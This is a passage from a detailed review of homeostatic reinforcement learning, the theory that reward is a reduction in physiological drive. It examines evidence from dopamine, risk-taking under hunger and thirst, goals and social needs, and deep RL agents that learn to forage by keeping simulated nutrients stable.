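Temporal-difference learning could also produce a burst if the mouse notices the drop before it identifies the taste. In the example, a drop of unknown fluid is worth 3.6 on average to a thirsty mouse, so its arrival produces a positive error. The taste of strong salt then lowers the value to −2.4, which produces an error of −6. By the same reasoning, a sodium-depleted mouse should respond to a drop of water with a burst and then a dip. Ozawa and colleagues describe only suppression in that case, which favours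 the idea that strong tastes are striking in themselves.

Experiments that change dopamine activity instead of recording it raise a more serious difficulty. In *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption*, Sandhu, Fernando and colleagues (2018) used light to excite dopamine cells in mice that were short of sodium and had salty jelly to eat. The mice ate less of the jelly, although salt should excite those cells in a depleted mouse. The stimulation wasn't aversive and didn't make the mice hyperactive. It also made hungry mice consume less sucrose. Inhibiting the cells had no effect on salt intake. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* likewise found that a dopamine blocker in the nucleus accumbens left rats' salt appetite unchanged, even though shutting down the whole area reduced their salt intake.

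The inhibition results are compatible with the theory, because an animal that already values salt can keep eating it for a while without a teaching signal. Ozawa and colleagues cite an experiment with this pattern, in which silencing dopamine cells during consumption did not change licking but weakened the animals' later response to food cues.

The results from stimulation are harder to explain. Sandhu and colleagues delivered a burst of light pulses every 5 seconds, whatever the mouse was doing, so the false reward would have reinforced resting or grooming as much as eating. That could make salt relatively less attractive. But such learning should build up and wear off gradually, whereas the drop in intake was rapid and reversible. Dopamine therefore seems to have an immediate effect on eating, as well as any role in learning. Triggering the bursts only when a mouse bit into the jelly would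 help to separate these effects, because a teaching signal with that timing should make the mouse eat more.

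## Tests against choices under deprivation

Besides the inverted U and learned anticipation, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) make three predictions about animal behavior, which they support with diagrams and simulations rather than experiments. There is more experimental evidence on how hunger and thirst affect an animal's willingness to gamble, but it fits the theory less well than the general finding of risk aversion suggests.

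### Three predictions from 2014

The first prediction is that an animal should take the relief first when one event reduces a deficit and another increases it by the same amount. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and will get both a drink that reduces the deficit by 2 units and a salty snack that increases it by 2. With D = x² and γ = 0.9, taking the drink first gives a reward of 8 and then −8, for a discounted total of 0.8. Taking the snack first gives −16 and then 16, for a total of −1.6.

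Almost any animal that discounts the future should also take the drink before the snack. If the drink were always worth 5 and the snack always −5, the total would be 0.5 with the drink first and −0.5 with the snack first. Temperature would make a better test, because the preferred order should depend on the animal's state. A rat that is too cold should choose warming before cooling, a rat that is too hot should choose the reverse, and a rat at its setpoint should be indifferent. Fixed values can't produce that reversal, but the older rule that multiplies need by amount can.

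The second prediction is that lever pressing will increase briefly after the dose is cut. Since this burst replaces one full dose, its size should depend on how much the dose is cut. Cutting the dose to a half should produce about two quick presses, and cutting it to a quarter about four. In the simulation, cutting it to an eighth produced eight. An explanation based on frustration alone would not predict these numbers.

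The third prediction is that animals fill up faster when more of their water comes by mouth. For McFarland's birds, this concerns how quickly they reached their total rather than how much they took. Drinking takes time that delivery by tube doesn't, which could hide the effect. The effect would also be smaller if birds can sense water arriving in the stomach, because water from the tube would then be somewhat rewarding too.

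### What deprivation should do to risk-taking

The curvature of the drive makes a hungry animal prefer a sure unit of food to an even chance of 0 or 2 units. It is harder to say whether that preference gets stronger or weaker as the animal gets hungrier.

One measure of risk aversion is the sure amount of food the animal would accept in place of the gamble. With D = x² and a deviation of 3, the gamble is worth 4 on average. A sure amount c is worth 6c − c², which equals 4 when c is about 0.76. At a deviation of 6, the gamble is worth 10 on average and the equivalent sure amount rises to about 0.90. The animal gives up less food to avoid the risk, so it has become less risk-averse.

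Other exponents don't change the direction. With a single need, D = x^(n/m), and aversion to a small gamble depends on the second derivative of drive divided by the first, which is

(n/m − 1)/x

This falls as x grows. Adding an unrelated need makes the expression more complicated, but its value still falls as x grows whenever n > m > 1. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function therefore predicts that animals below their setpoint will be risk-averse, and that they will become less so as they become more deprived.

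### Thirsty monkeys and hungry mice

Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013) found the opposite pattern in monkeys. In *Thirst-dependent Risk Preferences in Monkeys Identify a Primitive Form of Wealth*, trained rhesus macaques gambling for water became more risk-averse as they got thirstier. The monkeys looked left or right to choose between a sure amount of water and a 50% chance of an amount that was usually larger, according to *Monkey business* (2013), a University of Sydney press release. Early in training they chose at random and often took options that were worse in every respect. Once trained, they chose consistently and were slightly risk-averse on average.

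Yamada and colleagues tracked thirst by blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation* reports that osmolality fell as the monkeys drank, based on blood samples taken every 15 minutes while they worked for water. The press release wrongly states that the better-hydrated monkeys had higher osmolality.

Fujimoto and Minamimoto (2019), in *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys*, found a shift in the same direction without having monkeys choose between options. A picture showed each of three monkeys the offer for releasing a lever on time, which was either 1 to 4 drops of juice for certain or a given chance of 4 drops. Monkeys make more mistakes when they expect less, so their error rates indicated how much they valued each offer. Two of the monkeys generally liked risk and one disliked it,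 but all three became more willing to take risks as they drank.

Mice also became cautious when deprived. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, gave mice one lever that always delivered 0.01 ml of sugar solution and another that delivered more but less often, at the extreme 0.08 ml on one press in eight. Both levers gave the same amount on average. Mice with free access to food and water pressed them equally. After food or water deprivation they preferred the safe lever, but the preference faded over about 40 minutes as they drank.

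The mouse result is easier to reconcile with drive reduction than the monkey result, because the mouse experiment recorded how often the animals chose each lever rather than what sure amount they would accept. With D = x², a sure reward reduces drive more than a gamble with the same average, and the difference equals the gamble's variance at every level of deprivation. A deprived mouse should therefore prefer the safe lever, while a full mouse that can leave unwanted sugar gains nothing from either lever and should be indifferent. With a steeper drive, such as x³, the advantage of the safe lever also grows with deprivation.

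Yet the rewards in these experiments seem too small for the drive's curvature to matter. One of Fujimoto and Minamimoto's monkeys drank about 325 ml over some 1,340 trials, so 4 drops came to roughly 0.4 ml. If that monkey began the session 325 ml short of its setpoint and had a squared drive, it would give up less than a thousandth of the average reward to get a certain amount instead of an even chance of 0 or 0.4 ml. Even 10 ml short of its setpoint, it would give up only about 1%. The monkeys' attitudes to risk must have come mostly from something else. In Fujimoto and Minamimoto's models, the lasting differences between the monkeys come from distorted probabilities, because some animals treat a 50% chance as more than 50% and others treat it as less.

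### Hungry people

*Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2010) tested 19 men in three sessions a week apart. The men fasted for 14 hours and then ate a meal of 2,066 kilocalories. In each session they chose one lottery from each of 200 pairs, with prizes of up to £100. Each man did the task once while fasting, once just after the meal and once an hour later.

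The men chose the riskier lottery 37.4% of the time when fasting and 2.8 percentage points more often just after eating. Under the fitted model, an even chance of £30 or nothing was worth £8.45 to them before the meal and £9.40 after it. Hunger therefore made them slightly more cautious, as thirst did with the monkeys.

An hour after the meal, the average difference in how often the men took the risk was no longer significant. Those whose acyl-ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, fell a lot after eating tended to become more cautious, while those with a small fall tended to take more risks. The correlation explained about a fifth of the variation among 18 men.

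Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, included food and water as prizes, which are closer to the theory's subject. Each of the 55 participants came twice, once after four hours without food or drink and once straight after lunch. They chose between a small sure reward and a lottery for more of the same reward, which was money, water, or food (sweets or crackers). They then received the outcome of one choice of each type and had to stay for two hours with no other food or drink.

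On average, participants chose the lottery 49% of the time when deprived and 45% when full. Levy and colleagues say this replicates earlier evidence that hunger makes people more tolerant of risk. The result agrees with the ghrelin correlation in Symmonds and colleagues' study, but not with that study's comparison between fasting and just after eating, which showed the opposite effect.

A squared drive predicts a shift towards risk under deprivation, and some of the prizes were large enough for its curvature to matter, since the water lotteries went up to a litre. But deprivation also shifted people towards risk when the prize was money. Levy and colleagues modelled each person's value for an amount as that amount raised to a power, where 1 means indifference to risk and lower numbers mean aversion. In the pooled data, deprivation raised the power from 0.45 to 0.54 for water and from 0.59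 to 0.65 for money. Money couldn't relieve anyone's thirst during those two hours, so most of the shift probably reflects a general change in how people gamble.

People's choices also shifted in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Levy and colleagues' regression implies that someone who chose the lottery 20% of the time when full would choose it about 36% of the time when deprived, while someone at 80% would fall to about 67%. Random error produces some of this, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second test. But random error alone wouldn't reduce the spread between people, which was about a fifth smaller under deprivation.

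| Study | Subjects | Reward | Effect of deprivation on risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | Monkeys | Water | Increased |
| Fujimoto and Minamimoto | 3 monkeys | Juice | Increased |
| Leblond and colleagues | Mice | Sugar solution | Increased |
| Symmonds and colleagues | 19 men | Money | Increased compared with just after a meal |
| Levy and colleagues | 55 people | Money, food, water | Decreased on average, with attitudes converging |

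The human effects are small and may depend on how people learn the odds. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) tested 32 people and found that hunger changed their preferences for risks they had learned from experience but not for risks described to them in numbers. Symmonds et al. and Levy et al. both used described risks. The role of ghrelin is also uncertain. In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, Geysen, Brands et al. (2026) report no credible evidence that desacyl-ghrelin affects risk-taking, but Symmonds et al. measured a different form of the hormone.

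### When an animal should gamble

Risk-sensitive foraging theory bases its predictions on survival rather than drive. In the version that Symmonds and colleagues attribute to David Stephens, an animal must collect a certain amount of energy by the end of the day. Suppose a bird needs 10 units to survive the night and can feed in either of two places, which both yield 8 on average. Yields are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the steady place and 4 in the variable one. The bird's chance of getting at least 10 units is about 2% in the steady place and 31% in the variable one, so it should choose the variable place. If it needed only 6 units, its chances would be about 98% in the steady place and 69% in the variable one, so it should choose the steady place.

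Leblond and colleagues say their mice falsify this "budget rule", since deprivation made them avoid risk. The result falsifies the rule only if a hungry mouse is on course to starve. Under the rule, an animal should gamble when the safe option won't keep it alive, and a hungry mouse that can earn enough from the safe lever isn't in that position. Their stronger objection is that they doubt a wild animal can ever know in advance that the safe option won't be enough.

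A homeostatic learner would follow the budget rule if death carried a fixed penalty. Suppose an animal is 3 units short at dusk and will die if it is still at least 2 short after feeding. One sure unit leaves it 2 short. With D = x² and a penalty of 100, that choice is worth 5 − 100 = −95, whereas an even chance of 0 or 2 units is worth 4 − 50 = −46. If the animal could survive being 2 short but not 3, the sure unit would be worth 5 and the gamble would still be worth −46. No animal can learn this penalty from its own death, so the penalty, or a warning signal that comes before death, would have to evolve.

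The penalty explains why animals gamble close to starvation, but not why milder thirst made the monkeys more cautious. Explaining that caution requires drive to steepen faster as the animal approaches a lethal limit. For example, if an animal dies at a deviation of 10, drive at a deviation of x could be the logarithm of 10/(10 − x), which depends on the share of the animal's reserve that remains. The table gives the guaranteed amount that an animal would accept instead of an even chance of 0 or 2 units.

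| Drive | Deviation 3 | Deviation 6 | Deviation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Logarithm of 10/(10 − x) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Both drives make food more valuable to a hungrier animal, but only the second makes the animal more cautious. Combined with a penalty for death, the second drive would predict that the animal grows more cautious as long as the safe option is enough to survive on, and then suddenly switches to gambling. But it doesn't solve the problem of tiny rewards, because a few drops hardly change the remaining reserve.

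Experimenters can create such a threshold for people without starving them. Symmonds and colleagues cite studies by Pietras and colleagues in which an "earnings budget" replaced the energy budget and systematically influenced people's risky choices. These games can show that people adjust their risks to a target, but people can work out the best choice from the rules without any bodily drive. Symmonds and colleagues also cite an experiment in which starlings' attitudes to risk depended on whether food rewards came as relative gains or losses, even though their total intake was controlled. A drive that depends only on the body's reserves would not produce that difference.

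### A model of appetite in depression

Some people with depression lose their appetite and others eat more. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) used homeostatic reinforcement learning in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* to ask whether a change in interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, could produce both patterns. They multiplied the deviation term in the drive formula by a factor η (eta), which dulls the agent's sense of its deficit when it is below 1 and exaggerates it when it is above 1.

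Uchida and colleagues varied η between 0 and 2 in agents that began at an internal state of 100, with a setpoint of 200, and could either eat or do nothing. Agents with a low η got less reward from each meal, ate less often and accumulated more punishment. The researchers compare this result with brain-imaging evidence of reduced reward activity in depressed people who lose their appetite. A high η increased reward activity.

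In a second task, agents could take a small meal at the foot of a hill or use energy to climb to a large one at the top. Uchida and colleagues report that increased interoception impaired this goal-directed behaviour, and they link this pattern to depression with increased appetite. They also varied two ordinary learning parameters, the discount factor and β (beta). β controls how consistently an agent picks the action with the higher value.

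With only one need, η and β have the same effect on choice. Changing η multiplies every drive by a constant, and therefore every reward and learned value. The probability of choosing an action depends on β times its value, so an agent whose rewards are halved behaves like one whose β is halved. This may explain why a high η hurt performance on the hill. Larger learned values make the agent explore less, so it may settle for the small meal before it discovers the large one.

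Eating records from a task like this therefore couldn't distinguish a patient who senses hunger weakly from one who chooses less consistently. Measurements of reward activity might, because lowering η shrinks the reward signal itself. A task with two needs might also distinguish them. When both hungry and thirsty, someone whose sense of hunger alone is dulled should favour water, whereas someone with a low β should choose less consistently between food and water. Uchida and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated agents, so we don't yet know whether either description fits actual patients.

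A high η also leaves the setpoint at 200, where the agent's drive is lowest, so eating beyond that point is still punished, and more heavily than at a lower η. The model can represent people who respond more strongly to hunger, but to represent a lasting increase in how much someone eats, it would need a further change, such as a raised setpoint or a bonus for palatable food.

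## Whether all reward comes from internal needs

Most of the experiments described so far concern food, water, salt, temperature or drugs, which affect quantities that the body regulates. The theory could be right about all of them and still explain only part of what people and animals want.

Three claims about reward and drive are easy to confuse. The weakest is that some rewards are reductions in drive. A stronger claim is that all primary rewards, meaning those that reward an animal without prior learning, are reductions in drive. The strongest adds that everything else an animal values gets its value from primary rewards through learning.

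Keramati and Gutkin defend only the weakest claim. They restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system and leave social rewards and novelty as open problems, although their definition of primary reward as the power to restore internal balance sounds more ambitious. One reviewer pointed out that because the model leaves out sexual desire, their theorem that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable holds only for the rewards the model includes.

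In *A metabolic framework for reward*, Cohen and Atzil come closer to claiming that all reward comes from internal needs. They regard balancing energy spent against energy gained as a core computation of the brain, and argue that using less energy to run the body frees resources for other functions. A soft bed could then be rewarding even to an animal that has enough food and water.

The strongest claim relies on temporal-difference learning, through which a cue acquires value from the food it predicts. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks whether a cue can become valuable for its own sake. He describes a 2005 experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue preceded sugar water, then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that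 they wanted the cue itself, not as a means to get sugar.

A model-free learner would also keep pressing, because it stores the cue's value but not where that value came from. So the experiment is compatible with all value originating in needs, but it shows that a learned value can outlast the need or outcome that produced it. Rigoli adds that people acquire some of their ends by imitating others. Defenders of the strongest claim would have to show that imitation is itself rewarding because it meets a need, perhaps for approval.

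### Goals as setpoints

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend the theory to ambitions such as becoming a lawyer or climbing a mountain. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that nothing in nature gives an animal a score the way a video game does. They propose that people set goals for wealth, health or moral worth that act as setpoints. In their account, value is progress towards a goal, just as the value of a drink is progress towards the right level of water in the body.

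Adopting a goal could make some decisions easier. A student who compared careers by adding up the future rewards of each would have to consider an enormous number of possible lives. If she first adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, she only has to judge whether each step, such as studying for an exam, brings her closer to it.

Money seems to be a counterexample, because people who get richer often want even more. Juechems and Summerfield reply by citing a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. Suppose a driver aims for $200 a day. He works 8 hours when he earns $25 an hour and 5 hours when he earns $40, so he makes $400 in 13 hours. If he worked 6.5 hours each day, he would make $422.50 in the same time. A daily setpoint would explain why he gives up the extra money. But the finding is disputed. The economist Henry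 Farber later analysed all New York taxi trips over five years and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more.

The brain-imaging evidence comes from *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, by Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues. Participants stocked a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Three more lions would raise this to 5, while five more elephants would leave it at 2. Participants considered both the size of each offer and the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in one part of the frontal lobe tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in a neighbouring part tracked the imbalance itself.

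A homeostatic learner with two needs would require these signals. But the researchers paid people for keeping the animals in balance, so someone who cared only about money would have made similar choices. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the eventual conversion into money limits what the study can show. A better test would be to pay people for the total number of animals and check whether they still gave up money to balance them.

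The drive function also fits goals less well than it fits thirst. If a saver wants £10,000, a symmetrical drive makes £12,000 as bad as £8,000. If someone wants to write ten chapters and drive is the square of the number left, finishing the first chapter gives a reward of 100 − 81 = 19 and finishing the last gives a reward of 1. Yet people often work harder as they approach a goal, and Hull described rats running faster as they near food. A drive that was steepest near the setpoint could explain this, but it would no longer make a drink more valuable to a thirstier animal.

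Juechems and Summerfield also recognize that if people choose goals for their reward, it is circular to define reward simply as progress towards those goals. They suggest that innate needs give rise to simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones, and that other goals come from friends and advertising. The claim that all reward comes from internal needs would hold if needs generated every goal, but Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set goals, and think the process is partly arbitrary. They also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

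### A need for company

Social contact is a better candidate for a regulated need. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, in which mice that had been alone sought more contact than usual when they were reunited with others. Liu and colleagues also identified two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst and temperature. One group was active during isolation and the other during reunion. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus signals social need to dopamine cells the same way it signals bodily needs.

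A squared drive would produce the burst of contact after isolation, since company would be worth less and less as the mouse approached its setpoint. But the burst alone doesn't show that mice have a setpoint, because a companion may be more interesting after an absence. Researchers could test for a setpoint by giving mice extra contact that they hadn't chosen. If mice have one, they should then avoid company for a while, and after isolation they should make up roughly the amount of contact they missed.

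A social motive could be innate without being regulated. Rigoli reports that very young children in every culture studied spontaneously help others and seek to bond with adults. This counts against the view that children value people only because people bring food, but children could innately like company without having a preferred amount of it. The mouse cells make regulation more plausible, although social contact would add only one more variable to the list of needs.

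### Rewards without an obvious deficit

Curiosity is harder to explain, because a new fact or an unfamiliar place doesn't restore any known bodily quantity. For an experienced animal, exploration may have acquired value because it led to food in the past. But Rigoli notes that very young children are often drawn to novelty and surprise even when these bring no other benefit.

A better reply is that animals need a certain amount of stimulation, so too little is boring and too much is overwhelming. This could also explain why a mouse will press a lever that only turns on a light. But novelty wears off by itself, so a rat that stops exploring a maze may have had enough stimulation or may just have nothing left to discover there. An experimenter could test this by moving the rat straight into a second, unfamiliar maze. If the first had satisfied a general need, the rat should show little interest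 in the second. Without such evidence, the setpoint for stimulation is a guess. Yoshida and colleagues instead treat curiosity as a complement to homeostatic reward, which implies that reward has at least one other source.

Sexual reward looks more like an ordinary drive, because desire falls after mating and later recovers. Keramati and Gutkin cite the effect of hunger on sexual behaviour as an example of competition between needs. Their formula can produce this effect only if drive includes a sexual need, because an outcome that changes no internal variable has no value at any level of hunger.

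Sexual abstinence doesn't damage the body as dehydration does. Male rats that have stopped mating also often start again when they meet a new female. If mating had brought a single sexual need to its setpoint, no partner should be rewarding. A modeller could give the rat a separate need for each partner, but then the model could fit almost any pattern of mating. Drive reduction can describe how sexual desire rises and falls, but it doesn't identify a bodily quantity that mating protects.

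In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. Stimulation provides no food or water, and at some sites rats show little sign of becoming sated. One explanation is that it mimics the taste of food, so each pulse rewards a hungry rat as saccharin does, without reducing its hunger. If so, the rat should lose interest in the stimulation after a real meal.

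If the electrode instead triggers the prediction error directly, hunger needn't matter. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a fixed error of 5, each press raises the lever's stored value by 1, and the value never levels off because the error never shrinks to zero. Brain stimulation is then compatible with the claim that all natural rewards are reductions in drive. But it also shows that the brain's reward signal is not the same thing as a reduction in drive, since the signal can occur without one.

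Parental sacrifice is the hardest case, because the parent gives up its own stability. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival may itself be only a means to reproduction, and that parental sacrifice can override it. A defender of drive reduction could include the child's needs in the parent's drive:

D = x² + wy²

Here x is the parent's deviation, y is the child's, and w is how much the parent cares about the child. Suppose the parent is 3 units short of food and has 1 unit to give or eat. Eating it is worth 5. If w is 1/2, giving it to the child is worth more than 5 only when the child is more than 5.5 units short. So the parent gives up the food only when the child's need is much greater than its own.

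Yoshida and colleagues cite some evidence that care for others and bodily needs interact. In experiments, hunger altered parenting, and a shortage of energy made animals less likely to help others. But the formula doesn't explain death well. Under it, a parent that dies with no deficit loses nothing, as in the earlier case of an animal killed at its setpoint. The parent should therefore be willing to die to spare its child a single missed meal, unless the modeller adds a penalty for death. The child's hunger also isn't part of the parent's internal state. Evolution could have made parents respond to it as if it were, but then reproduction explains the parent's concern, and drive is only the mechanism.

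### When a setpoint explains nothing

Adding a new need for every awkward case leads to the triviality objection. Suppose that U measures how much someone likes a situation, and that it has a maximum, U*. Define drive as

D = U* − U

If drive is defined as how far utility, U, is below its maximum, then a fall in drive is just a rise in U. Any preference with a maximum can be written this way, so the fact that a choice reduces drive in this sense doesn't show that it meets an internal need.

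A desire that seems limitless can still be modelled with a setpoint, as long as the setpoint is far enough away. Suppose a stamp collector has no stamps and a setpoint of 1,000. If the drive is the square of the deficit, the first stamp is worth 1,999 and the second 1,997. The values fall so slowly that the collector would seem to want as many stamps as possible.

To avoid this, researchers have to identify the regulated variable and its setpoint without relying on the choices they want to explain. They can nearly do this for sodium. In experiments by Bazzino and colleagues, sodium-depleted rats lost interest in salt after receiving about as much sodium as depletion typically removes, an amount the researchers could estimate from physiology rather than from the rats' behavior.

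The setpoint for body temperature has an even clearer biological basis. When a reviewer objected that setpoints had no biological counterpart, Keramati and Gutkin pointed to two kinds of cell in the hypothalamus, one that fires faster as the body warms and one that doesn't respond to temperature. The two kinds have opposite effects on the cells that make the body lose or produce heat, and these effects balance at about 37°C. This balance point varies between people and shifts with hormone levels, but researchers can study it without asking whether an animal finds warmth rewarding. No one has identified a comparable mechanism for curiosity or career ambitions.

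Body weight is a harder case, because on the "settling point" view the brain has no target for it. Suppose a person eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 per kilogram of body weight. Their weight will settle at 80 kg, where they burn as much as they eat. If richer food raises their intake to 2,700, their weight will settle at 90 kg.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the same mathematics describes setpoints and settling points. This is true of the weight at which an animal stabilizes. But a lake also settles at the level where inflow equals outflow, and rain is not a reward for the lake. A balance point can explain motivation only if the animal's distance from it affects how much the animal wants food.

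The difference would show up if the 80 kg person lost 10 kg. In the simple settling-point example, they would still eat 2,400 kilocalories but burn only 2,100, so they would regain weight without any increase in appetite. Drive reduction predicts that food would become more rewarding. Appetite can also change in more realistic settling-point models, so an increase in appetite wouldn't rule out all of them.

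Physiological evidence suggests that body fat affects reward. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which reduces both feeding and the activity of dopamine cells. A fall in leptin after weight loss could therefore make food more rewarding. But another reviewer objected that sensing the body's energy supply doesn't prove that the brain regulates it around a setpoint. Leptin might suppress appetite more and more as fat increases, without any target level of fat. If the level at which fat settles changes whenever the food supply does, researchers need another way to predict it.

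### Reward as whatever helped reproduction

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto looked to evolution for the origin of reward. In their account, which they developed further with Jonathan Sorg in 2010, a fitness function scores an animal's whole life by how well it serves reproduction. Different reward functions produce different learners, and the best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

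The best reward function needn't be fitness itself. An animal can't wait until the end of its life to learn whether its choices were good, so it needs earlier signals. One of the researchers' simulations shows that it can help to reward behaviour that meets no current need. Food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of an agent's life. The most successful reward functions encouraged agents to open boxes from the start, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for relieving hunger would have had no reason to practise opening boxes before then.

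On this account, drive reduction is one good way to design a reward. It works well for water because dehydration is dangerous and drinking corrects it. Rewards for exploration, sex and caring for offspring can evolve alongside it without having setpoints of their own. The account also suggests why animals might have evolved rewards based on changes in drive instead of penalties based on its level. As the comparison with reward shaping showed, rewarding progress can speed up learning, and an animal that learns quickly is more likely to survive.

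The evolutionary account also has a triviality problem, since a theorist can invent a reproductive benefit for almost any reward. To make a prediction, researchers have to specify the environment, the fitness function and the learner's abilities in advance. For example, they could predict that animals whose food supply changes often will find exploration more rewarding than related animals with a stable supply do. Drive reduction alone doesn't predict this difference.

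### Surprise in place of reward

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does not use the concept of reward. It describes animals as acting to avoid surprise, which here means being in a state that is improbable for that kind of animal. A fish out of water is in a surprising state in this sense, even if it expected to be caught.

Under Keramati and Gutkin's assumption that the probability of an internal state, p(H), is proportional to e^(−D), surprise equals drive plus a constant. The constant cancels when one state is compared with another, so drive-reduction reward is exactly the fall in surprise:

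r = D(H) − D(H + K) = ln p(H + K) − ln p(H)

The match doesn't depend on whether D describes thirst, because any drive that rises steeply enough away from the setpoint can be turned into probabilities in this way. Active inference therefore faces the triviality objection too. If theorists can choose the probabilities to fit an animal's preferences, saying that the animal avoids surprise explains no more than saying that it reduces drive.

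Keramati and Gutkin interpret the match to mean that active inference describes the problem the brain has to solve, while their own theory describes an algorithm for solving it. One of their reviewers, who said he had proposed the free energy principle, on which active inference is based, disagreed. He found it "a little self-evident" that reinforcement learning could be applied to homeostasis, and argued that predictive coding, in which the brain continually corrects its predictions about its inputs, better explains the mechanism.

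The theories differ more clearly when an animal has no deficit. In active inference, an agent judges a plan by how likely it is to lead to preferred states and by how much it will reduce uncertainty about the world. Suppose a rat at its setpoint can enter one of two corridors, neither of which contains food or water. It knows one well, and the other will show it which of two equally likely layouts a maze has. Drive reduction gives both corridors a value of zero, but active inference gives learning the layout a value of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the agent should choose the unfamiliar corridor. If drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint, the agent should accept a one-step deviation of up to about 0.8 to get the information.

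This comparison depends on the scale of drive, which doesn't affect the best policy in homeostatic reinforcement learning. In active inference, doubling every drive would double the weight of deviations relative to information, so the agent should explore less when exploring disturbs its internal state. Researchers could test this by estimating drive from how often animals occupy different internal states, then predicting how much discomfort the animals will accept to learn something useless for their current needs.

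Discounting provides another possible test. The same reviewer argued that in Bayesian theories, which include active inference, how much an animal discounts the future should depend on how unpredictable its surroundings are, so it should discount more steeply when conditions change often. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem requires the discount factor γ to be below 1 but doesn't specify its value. Finding that animals adjust their discounting this way would therefore support the Bayesian account without contradicting drive reduction.

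## Artificial agents trained only to keep internal variables stable

An engineer can build an agent whose needs account for everything it values, whether or not this is true of animals. The engineer gives the agent a simulated body whose variables drift, a world that contains what the body needs, and a neural network that controls its movements. The agent's only reward is drive reduction, so it learns any skill, such as walking or finding food, because that skill helps return its internal variables to their setpoints.

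Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) note in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* that earlier studies of this kind covered only small problems. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of stored values with neural networks, made larger ones practical.

### A body that runs down

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical design. The agent has a four-legged body with eight motorized joints and lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. It has two imaginary nutrients, also called red and blue, each with a setpoint of 0. Both fall by 0.00015 per step, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. Eating a ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient of that colour. If either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1, the agent dies and the episode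 ends.

An agent that starts at its setpoint and eats nothing dies after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes. To stay at the setpoint, it has to eat one ball of each colour every 33 seconds.

The network receives 69 numbers at each step. Of these, 27 describe the body's posture and movement, 40 give the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in 20 directions, and 2 are the nutrient levels. The network outputs a torque for each joint.

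Drive is the sum of the squared deviations, and the main reward is 100 times the fall in drive. If the agent is 0.3 short of red and has no blue deficit, eating a red ball lowers its drive from 0.09 to 0.04, for a reward of 5. The drink in the corridor example earns the same reward, because one ball corresponds to one unit. At that deficit, the agent loses about 0.009 in reward per step between meals.

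Yoshida and colleagues reward drive reduction but also subtract small penalties for leaning and for using torque. If they measure lean in radians, an agent that leaned by 1 radian would lose 0.005 per step. Over the 667 steps that a ball lasts, this adds up to 3.3, most of the value of the meal. So the agent's upright posture may result as much from this penalty as from hunger.

### One round of training

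The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method that uses two neural networks. The policy network assigns probabilities to the possible torques, and the value network predicts the discounted future reward from the current state.

In each round, the current policy first controls agents in ten parallel simulations, which produce up to 300,000 steps of experience. PPO then compares the rewards that followed each action with the value network's prediction. If an agent turned towards a ball, PPO makes the torques it used more likely in similar situations if it did better than predicted, and less likely if it did worse. PPO also corrects the value network's predictions.

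A single batch of experience can be misleading, so PPO limits how much the policy can change in response to it. Once an action is 30% more likely than it was when the agents collected the data, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective. Yoshida and colleagues trained on each batch 30 times, then discarded it and collected another with the new policy. After 500 rounds, the agents had up to 150 million steps of experience, or about 87 days of simulated time.

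An untrained agent moves its joints more or less at random. Now and then it lurches onto a ball and receives a reward. It learns to assign higher value to the situations just before a reward and to the movements that lead to them. The agent therefore learns to walk as a side effect of regulating its nutrients.

### What the agents learned

Naoto Yoshida built an early agent trained only to keep its internal variables stable in 2017. It took either lists of numbers or images as input and chose from a fixed set of actions. According to Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Yoshida treated homeostasis as a survival problem, in which the agent maximizes its probability of surviving many steps. That probability is the product of the chances, p, of surviving each step. Its logarithm is the sum of the values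 of ln p, so the agent maximizes survival by minimizing the sum of −ln p, which acts as a drive at every step.

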